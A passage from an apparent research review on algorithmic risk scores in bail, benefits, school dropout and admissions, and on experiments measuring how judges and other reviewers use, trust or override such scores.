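| 1.00 (perfect) | 200 | 0 |

A score at the top of the range for pretrial tools identifies twice as many of the people who would miss court as a random draw would. Yet more than half of those detained would have come to court, and 115 of the people released would fail to appear. A defendant with a high score would probably have come to court, though he was more likely to miss it than the people the court released.

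Judges usually want to know how large a defendant's risk is, as well as how it ranks against others, but very few validation studies report whether the scores are calibrated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates than in studies of arrests, because arrest records depend partly on policing, while a court can record missed dates for everyone it releases.

### Lay people against COMPAS

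*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. The 400 participants, recruited online, each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Florida data behind the dispute over COMPAS and race. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They were correct 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

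The result matters in American courts, which can exclude expert testimony that only tells jurors what they could work out for themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes how commentators have used Dressel and Farid's study to argue that formal risk assessments are no more accurate than lay judgement. The article argues in response that the assessments can correct the common mistaken belief that people who have recently been violent will probably be violent again.

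Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original experiment had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few relevant facts and got immediate feedback. About half of the defendants had been arrested again, so not knowing how common reoffending was would not have hurt participants' accuracy much. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. They randomly chose who received feedback, told everyone the base rate, and asked for a probability instead of a yes or no.

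For arrests of any kind, they got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. The result was very different for violent crime, for which only 11% of the same defendants were arrested.

| Share of correct predictions | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New arrest for violent crime (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
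| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own model | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is arrested | 52% | 89% |

Participants without feedback overestimated the risk, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violent arrests were. Participants who got feedback became less likely to predict an arrest, and by the last ten questions they had closed most of the gap. But the last row shows that COMPAS was no more accurate than a rule that predicted nobody would be arrested, which can happen with any rare outcome.

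Ranking people by risk is a better test of whether the forecaster can tell them apart. Lin and colleagues also used records of 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison. Some participants read descriptions with ten more facts, on subjects such as work and drinking. The half of the group that these participants thought riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected from a random half. The half that a widely used checklist, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, rated riskiest included 74%, and the half that the researchers' own model rated riskiest included 80%.

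The extra facts hardly improved the participants' predictions, but the researchers' model ranked people more accurately with them. People predicted about as well as the models when a few facts were enough, and less well when there was more to weigh. The older reviews found the same weakness at combining information.

The participants were not judges, so the experiment can't show how well judges predict. Judges have more experience and see the defendant in person, but they also have to deal with irrelevant details that the researchers left out, and they seldom learn what happened to the people released. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' own estimates of risk and later show them the outcomes. In the experiment, this kind of feedback corrected participants' tendency to expect too much crime, but the researchers think it would be harder to improve the way judges rank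 defendants.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing scores with real judges is harder, because a court only learns what released defendants do. Nobody knows which of the jailed defendants would have missed a hearing if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty arrive with a relative who promises to bring them to court. The judge releases them, and 5 miss their hearing. The other 50 arrive alone, and the judge jails them. If released, 25 of them would have missed their hearing. The court data show only that 10% of the released defendants missed court, so a model trained on the data would recommend releasing all 100 and predict 10 absences, when there would be 30. A researcher who trusted the data would conclude that the judge had jailed 50 people for no good reason, but the judge had used information that the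 model lacked.

Some researchers assume that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, though this may be wrong. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made this assumption when they simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool. In their simulation, fewer people went to prison and slightly more reoffended.

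*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoided much of the guesswork in comparing judges with risk scores by studying bail decisions in New York City, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random and where some judges were much more lenient than others. Judges can also look like bad forecasters if their decisions reflect aims other than preventing missed hearings and new crimes. Studying bail reduces this problem because the law limited judges to considering the risk of what a defendant might do before trial.

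Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Because defendants are assigned to judges at random, the two groups of defendants are alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. A researcher can take the 90 people the lenient judges released, use the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest, and count those 10 as jailed. That leaves 80 released people, as many as under the strict judges, and the researcher knows what all of them did. If fewer of them missed court than of the 80 the strict judges released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges.

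This method gives no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations for them under several assumptions about how much the judges might have known that the records didn't show.

In simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city couldn't get both reductions in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

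The simulations assume that judges follow every recommendation, and they test an algorithm that the researchers built from a large set of local records. They don't show that a simple checklist bought from elsewhere would do as well. In an experiment in a Wisconsin court, recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple checklist, were wrong more often than the decisions of judges who didn't have it.

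### What judges get wrong

In the New York data, Kleinberg and colleagues also found that judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, and that the current charge misled them. Judges tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people who faced serious charges as dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that judges give the charge too much weight because it comes to mind so easily.

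Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest, so some of these people were unlikely to cause any trouble.

The researchers trained a model to copy the judges' decisions, without any data on what defendants did afterwards. Its decisions would have prevented more crime than the judges' own. Such a model reproduces the judges' general approach but treats identical files the same way, while a judge may decide them differently on different days. Some of the judges' error therefore seems to have been inconsistency, which a court could reduce even without knowing better which facts predict crime.

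The judges may have had good reasons that the data don't show. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that gives them as much benefit of the doubt as possible. A judge who predicts accurately, and who has a fixed view of how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed hearing, releases everyone below some threshold of risk and jails everyone above it. The average risk of the people released can therefore never be higher than that of the people jailed, whatever the threshold is and whatever private information the judge uses.

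Suppose that 40% of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, while at most 20% of the people the judge jails from another group of the same race and age would have missed it. No single risk threshold fits both decisions, so the judge must have misjudged somebody's risk. The 20% is an upper limit because nobody can see what jailed people would have done. It is estimated from the outcomes of similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

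*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 in all. Twelve judges failed the test when it allowed them different thresholds for defendants of different race and age. Some of those failures could be due to chance, since there were 25 tests, but 5 judges (20%) still failed after a correction for this. Under other assumptions about which defendants a judge might want to treat more leniently, between 24% and 32% failed. Counting new arrests as well as missed hearings raised the share to at least 64%.

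The judges who failed did not distinguish enough between defendants whose records pointed to low risk and those whose records pointed to high risk. Their largest errors were always among the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk or the fifth with the highest, and mostly concerned black defendants. Every judge passed for defendants in the middle of the risk range.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a judge predicts well, because the test detects only mistakes that no threshold could explain. A judge who predicts well could also fail it. A judge might be reluctant to jail married people, for example, and the data don't record marital status. If married defendants missed court more often, the judge's leniency would look like bad prediction. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so judges may decide differently now.

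Rambachan then asked whether an algorithm should replace the judges. Using it only for the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes improved on the existing system. Whether using it for every decision was also an improvement was less clear, and depended on how much weight society gives to needless detention. In this court, at least, a score was most useful for defendants with clearly good or clearly bad records, and had no proven advantage for those in between.

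### Lenders and employers have the same blind spot

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Most have nothing like New York's random assignment to help them. A model trained on their records can appear accurate for the people they accepted and still be wrong about those they rejected.

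*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) offers a theory that a model trained on recruiters' decisions can be less biased than the recruiters if those decisions are inconsistent enough. If recruiters usually reject applicants from little-known universities but sometimes let one through, the files will include a few who were hired and did well, and the model can learn from them. If the recruiters reject every such applicant, the model has no evidence against the bias and will repeat it or make it worse.

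So inconsistency is useful in training data, although it makes a judge's decisions less accurate. An employer or lender can create the same variety on purpose by accepting a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, much as the British benefits department sends some low-risk requests to staff. Lenders lose money when these loans go bad, but this is the most direct way to find out whom the model wrongly rejects.

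### A better prediction may not help anyone

Even a score that predicts better than any human may not improve anyone's life. Wisconsin's public schools have a statewide early warning system that estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out so that schools can offer help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data. According to a review, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), the study suggested that the system had little or no effect on pupils' success.

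Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools may not need individual predictions to direct help to students at risk of dropping out, even if the predictions are highly accurate and the help works. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news organisation that had investigated Wisconsin's dropout prediction system, that the state is so segregated that data about whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as data about individual students.

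For example, suppose a state has ten schools with 1,000 pupils each. At two of them 25% of pupils drop out, and at the other eight 2% do, so the two schools account for 500 of the 660 dropouts. A state that pays for more teachers and counsellors at those two schools reaches three-quarters of the pupils it is worried about without scoring any of them. This wouldn't work if dropouts were spread evenly across the schools, and the state would need to know more about individual pupils.

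The argument also depends on what the prediction is used for. Errors about individuals matter much more when the prediction leads to a penalty than when it leads to help. A school can give extra teaching to everyone, because it does no harm to a pupil who would have graduated anyway, but a court can't jail every defendant from a neighbourhood.

Liu and colleagues propose that agencies judge a score by what changes when staff start to use it. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used students' data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, including the advisers who talked to the students, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

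The Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to detect a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a less successful example. In an outside evaluation, it raised an alert for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have missed 82% of sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance. But staff who receive that many alerts may start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

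A fair evaluation also has to compare the risk score with the right alternative. For bail, that is usually a judge who decides alone. For housing vouchers, Liu and colleagues point out that it may be a list of priority groups that officials wrote by hand, or a larger housing budget. The alternative can be hard to observe when a government changes several things at once. In 2017, New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail and began requiring judges to consider a risk score, so either reform could explain a later change in who went to jail.

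## Experiments on people who review algorithmic advice

An agency with an accurate algorithm still has to decide how its staff should use it. Employees who see the algorithm's advice and keep the final say may decide better than they or the algorithm would alone, or they may decide less accurately than the algorithm alone. To find out, researchers choose at random who sees the advice, then compare both groups' decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone.

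### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green and Chen (2019) describe two common results in *Disparate Interactions*. People make omission errors when they fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, and commission errors when they follow it despite contrary information. For example, an employee makes a commission error by stopping a payment because of a flag, although a letter in the file explains the discrepancy. People may also feel less responsible for a decision if the machine seems to be in charge.

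The opposite mistake is unwarranted distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. People are less tolerant of an algorithm's errors than of another person's, so they may go back to their own judgement even when it is worse.

On a yes-or-no question, an override either corrects an error or creates one, so review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Suppose a score classifies 80 of 100 claimants correctly and a reviewer overrides it for 20 of them. The agency makes 84 correct decisions if 12 of the overrides are correct, but only 76 if 8 are.

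### Laboratory tests with defendants and borrowers

Green and Chen recruited 554 people online and asked each to estimate, for 25 real defendants, the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. The researchers had built a risk score from five facts about each defendant, such as age and number of earlier arrests. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of COMPAS and other scores in use. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the score beside each defendant's description. Each estimate earned up to 8 cents. If the defendant neither missed court nor was arrested, an estimate of 0% earned the full amount, 50% earned three-quarters of it, and 100% earned nothing. Under this rule, participants could expect to earn the most by giving their honest estimates.

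Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did, and would have earned more by copying it. Participants who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate for a defendant from people who didn't see the score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score. If people without the score estimate 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%, the influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score when the defendant was black. The score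 didn't use race, so this difference came from how people used it.

Green and Chen ran a larger experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, adding loan decisions and testing several ways of presenting the score. Almost all of them made people's predictions more accurate, but none led people to rely on the score more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The racial bias remained with every way of presenting the score.

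Participants in the 2019 bail experiment read the five facts that the score used, plus the defendant's race and sex, so they had little extra information with which to correct the score. The experiment shows that people are bad at combining a score with their own reading of the same record, but it didn't test whether a caseworker who has met the claimant would do better.

Seeing a risk score may also change how much people care about risk. A judge, for example, has to balance the risk that a defendant will commit a crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that a score may lead people to give more weight to risk at the expense of other values, and their experiments supported this. A score can therefore improve people's predictions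 and still make their decisions worse.

Other experiments tested whether people notice bad advice. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people could hand a prediction task to an algorithm or to an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong advice presented as coming from an AI system affected people's judgements of defendants.

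### Combining the results of many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If people average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

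People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Chance tends to make the better of two measured averages look better than it is, so the true loss may be a little smaller.

The average conceals a sharp split. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered performance, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, with the same design, an equally accurate AI and the same pool of participants:

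| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the cases Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They hypothesise that people who are good at a task know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. The experiments varied so much that their average result is a poor forecast for any particular office. Most researchers also built their own tasks, which may not resemble the way agencies use AI.

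The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the small subset of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the results match those of the analysis they did themselves.

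If the law requires an official to decide, the experiments suggest that deciding with an algorithm's score is usually better than deciding without one. If an agency could lawfully let the score decide, and the score is more accurate than its staff, asking staff to approve every decision will probably lower accuracy.

Dividing a task between people and AI may work better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts in advance, and the combined result was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, though experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too.

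### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Most participants in laboratory experiments are not judges, and their answers don't affect whether anyone goes to jail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied the PSA pretrial checklist in real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail, which requires the arrested person to deposit money before release, and a signature bond, which doesn't. The PSA scores the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

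The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final results could differ.

The judge could err by giving a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. Because of the selective-labels problem, researchers cannot observe which bail requirements were needless, but the random assignment lets them measure how much the score changes the rate of this error.

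Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 550 people who commit no new crime and 150 who do. With the score, the judge gives them to 540 and 145. Because cases were assigned a score at random, both halves contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. With the score, 10 fewer of these people got one, so about 10 more must have faced needless cash bail. The score would then have prevented 5 harmful releases and caused 10 needless bail orders.

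In the real data, the judge's error rate was the same with and without the recommendation. The researchers also found no significant change in either kind of error, or among white, non-white, male or female defendants separately. The judge agreed with the recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them, but still went against them in slightly more than 30% of cases, and these overrides weren't reliably correct.

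Judges made the decision in every case in the trial, so the researchers had to work out how the PSA would have done on its own. If the PSA recommended bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the records show whether the person committed a crime. If the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required bail, nobody knows whether the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for the PSA. The range was narrow enough to be useful because the PSA was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed.

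Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear reduction in new crimes by people on signature bonds. Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied the relative weight of the two errors. The judge did better than the PSA if a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and they didn't favour the PSA at any weighting from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an older open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

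This result doesn't quite fit the meta-analysis, in which advice from a weaker algorithm tended to help people who were better at the task. One possible reason is that the PSA uses only age and criminal history, which the judge could probably already see. The researchers calculated that the recommendation was worth showing only for people who had high scores for both missing court and new crime and were also flagged for violence. Even then, it would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

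In an earlier analysis of the trial, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the score had little effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on courts concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. These results concern American scores based on a few facts, and a more accurate score might have more influence.

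### Two scores for the same applicant

If the score has little influence on the reviewer, its flaws may have little influence too. One flaw is that equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changed admissions decisions at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in one cycle.

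Showing officers deliberately unfavourable scores would have been unethical, so the researchers trained two models to predict admission. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on data from one earlier year and the other on data from two. The models were similarly accurate, but their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average. Officers saw one of the two ratings, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it.

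When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose higher rating they saw and 4.0% of those whose lower rating they saw. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow steadily as the gap between the ratings widened. The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point.

That is good evidence that the rating didn't determine the decision. But only about 4% of applicants get in, so an effect of one percentage point would still matter, because it would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter.

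Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have given the rating little weight, or may have used it while ignoring small differences. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which have different consequences. If officers barely use the rating, it does little harm or good. The experiment also couldn't test whether officers admitted the right people, because there is no agreed standard for who should be admitted.

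The university had told officers to treat the rating as a rough guide to where to focus, and the rating did not decide any application on its own. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. The result might be very different in a benefits office where a high score stops a payment and staff have two minutes for each file.

### When the file contains the answer

Some decisions depend on something a reviewer can check immediately, such as a date in a contract, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next month.

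When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the other side without a trial. This is called a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year from companies collecting debts. Staff spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 188 requests that the court had granted. Human reviewers had missed that 4% should have been refused outright, that the amount should have been reduced in 10%, and that another 32% had errors the company should have corrected first.

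The researchers then built an assistant with a language model. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant lines of the file, which the user can open and check. They tested it on 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. The students did half of the reviews with the assistant.

With the assistant, the students' average accuracy on a requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and they took 26% less time. The assistant alone was about 93% accurate. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the margins were small enough to be due to chance. Unaided students caught 61% of the requests whose amount didn't match the original complaint, and students with the assistant caught 94%.

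The gains were largest where a student would otherwise have had to search the file, which averaged 55 pages. Confirming a quoted payment date takes much less time than finding it. Students still accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The type of explanation may matter. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations of how an AI reached its answer made people rely more on wrong answers, while evidence that people could check reduced that reliance. Explanations of all kinds made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but were associated with larger gains over unaided people in the 2026 one. A reviewer who sees only a risk score has no such evidence to check.

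Unlike court staff, the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The machine helped them review requests from debt collectors and made no decisions for them to check. The study shows how to make checking easier, but it is less direct evidence on what happens when a machine has already decided.

Face recognition is closer to that situation, because the algorithm declares a match and a person checks it. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photographs each. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had rated as very similar, and three showed the same person twice. The nine pairs covered three ranges of similarity, from pairs that only a loose security setting would accept as matches to pairs that a much stricter setting would also accept.

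| | Share of volunteers' answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| Different people, accepted by the algorithm only at loose settings | More than 90% |
| Different people, accepted even at strict settings | About 80% |
| The same person | 67% |

Even untrained reviewers can catch most false matches. Making an algorithm stricter leaves fewer for them to find, but they did worse on those that remained, because those pairs look most alike. At the strict setting, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many of one algorithm's false matches as another's, although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

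The last row of the table shows that reviewers also reject genuine matches. Suppose a border gate accepts 10,000 genuine travellers and 10 impostors, and an officer reviews every match and catches 8 of the impostors. If the officer also rejects 1% of the genuine travellers, 100 people will be stopped by mistake. At the volunteers' rate of 33%, it would be 3,300. The real rate would probably be much lower, because the researchers chose genuine pairs that looked unusually different, and most of the pairs in the test were of different people. But when an automated system makes few errors, even a careful reviewer can add more errors than they remove.

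To avoid influencing the volunteers, Edakoth and colleagues never showed them the algorithm's decisions. An officer who knows that the algorithm returned a match may be less likely to reject it.

### What short trials can't show

The volunteers who compared faces usually finished within 10 minutes, and the law students' session lasted four hours, but a benefits officer may use the same score for ten years. Over that time, the officer might learn which flags to distrust, stop reading the flags because most are false, or stop checking because the score is usually right.

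Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They recommend measuring several effects separately. Suppose, for example, that officers decide 70% of cases correctly before they have ever used an algorithm's score, 75% when they first see it, 68% after a year with it, and 64% if the agency then takes it away.

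| Effect | Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, compared with never having the score | +5 points |
| Habituation | A year of use, compared with first use | −7 points |
| Global | A year of use, compared with never having the score | −2 points |
| Skilling | Score removed after a year, compared with never having it | −6 points |

A trial that lasted an afternoon would measure only the 5-point gain. The agency would adopt the score, and a year later its decisions would be worse than before. Going back would also be hard, because its staff would have lost some of their skill.

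Trials that randomise case by case have another problem, which is that seeing the score in some cases can affect decisions in others. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the score, so what the judge learned from it could have affected the cases without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to reduce this risk. Imai and colleagues had tested for such carry-over and found none, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

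Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning decision-makers to groups. Some would always have the algorithm's score, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with experienced ones on the same date would show habituation. Comparing people who have just lost the score with people who never had it would show whether using it had reduced their skill. The experiment needs more decision-makers than a county court with a few judges has, and it must run long enough for habits to form.

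## What officials do when they can override a score

Few trials follow officials for years, but courts and agencies keep records of the scores their staff saw and the decisions they made. Researchers can count the overrides in these records, but they need a suitable comparison to tell whether the overrides improved decisions. An official who rejects half of the recommendations may be correcting a bad score or ignoring a good one.

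### Bail judges in an American city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and criminal history. It recommends detention for the defendants with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of the total, and release for everyone else. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

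Some of these overrides have nothing to do with prediction. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people will reject many detention recommendations, even if they agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest scores. If more of the judge's 80 missed court or were arrested again, the judge had chosen less well than the algorithm.

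As in the New York bail study, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which helped the researchers deal with the selective-labels problem. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the outcomes for those defendants show roughly how the whole group would have behaved. Where no judge had released a whole group, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

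On average, the people judges released missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often than the algorithm's choices would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 40%.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. That implies only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, although a small error in the estimate would change that number a lot. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate among released people but raised the total from about 13 to nearly 15 per 100 defendants.

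As in New York, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but the judges might have cared more about violence than missed hearings. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. A more complex algorithm trained on the same facts did better than 95% of judges.

### What the better judges used

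To study the remaining 10%, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They classed judges as weaker if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and as better otherwise. The division is rough, since the better group includes judges whose results were unclear. But judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half, so the differences weren't just luck. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

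The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same scores and for similar defendants. The researchers trained models to imitate each group's decisions, using only facts that the algorithm also used. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not use.

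Most of that information was in a written report, which gave the charge, the defendant's address and telephone number, and any warnings from a court officer, for example that the defendant might threaten a victim. Judges usually decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Weaker judges were harsher than better judges towards defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient towards defendants with a warning on file, although the warnings did predict misconduct.

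Weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, although the report contained nothing about whether the defendant could pay. Better judges more often released people on conditions such as supervision or addiction treatment. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race. Treatment and supervision may prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' advantage may come from helping defendants rather than predicting what they would do.

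The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the judge did better than the Public Safety Assessment, but the two studies measured different things. The Wisconsin researchers compared the judge's decisions with the assessment's recommendations without adjusting for how harsh each was. The recommendations were harsher, so the judge got credit for avoiding some unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and measured only whether the judges or the algorithm better identified risky defendants. The city they studied had also built its algorithm from records of its own defendants,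 whereas the Public Safety Assessment is a general checklist. A county court with only a few judges may also happen to have good ones.

### When the advice changes but the score does not

Kentucky's experience helps test whether a recommendation influences judges apart from the prediction behind it. From March 2011, a court officer gave each arrested person a score from 0 to 24, based on 12 yes-or-no questions. The officer then phoned a judge and could say whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. Judges could override this recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The state didn't change how it calculated the scores.

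Money bail can mean months in jail for someone who can't pay. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who faced drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018. He spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay $7,500 in bail.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

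Albright also compared people with nearly the same score who fell on either side of a border between risk levels. The table shows how much more often judges granted release without money bail to people just below each border than to people just above it.

| Border | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points), where the law's advice differs | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
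| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points), where the advice is the same | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

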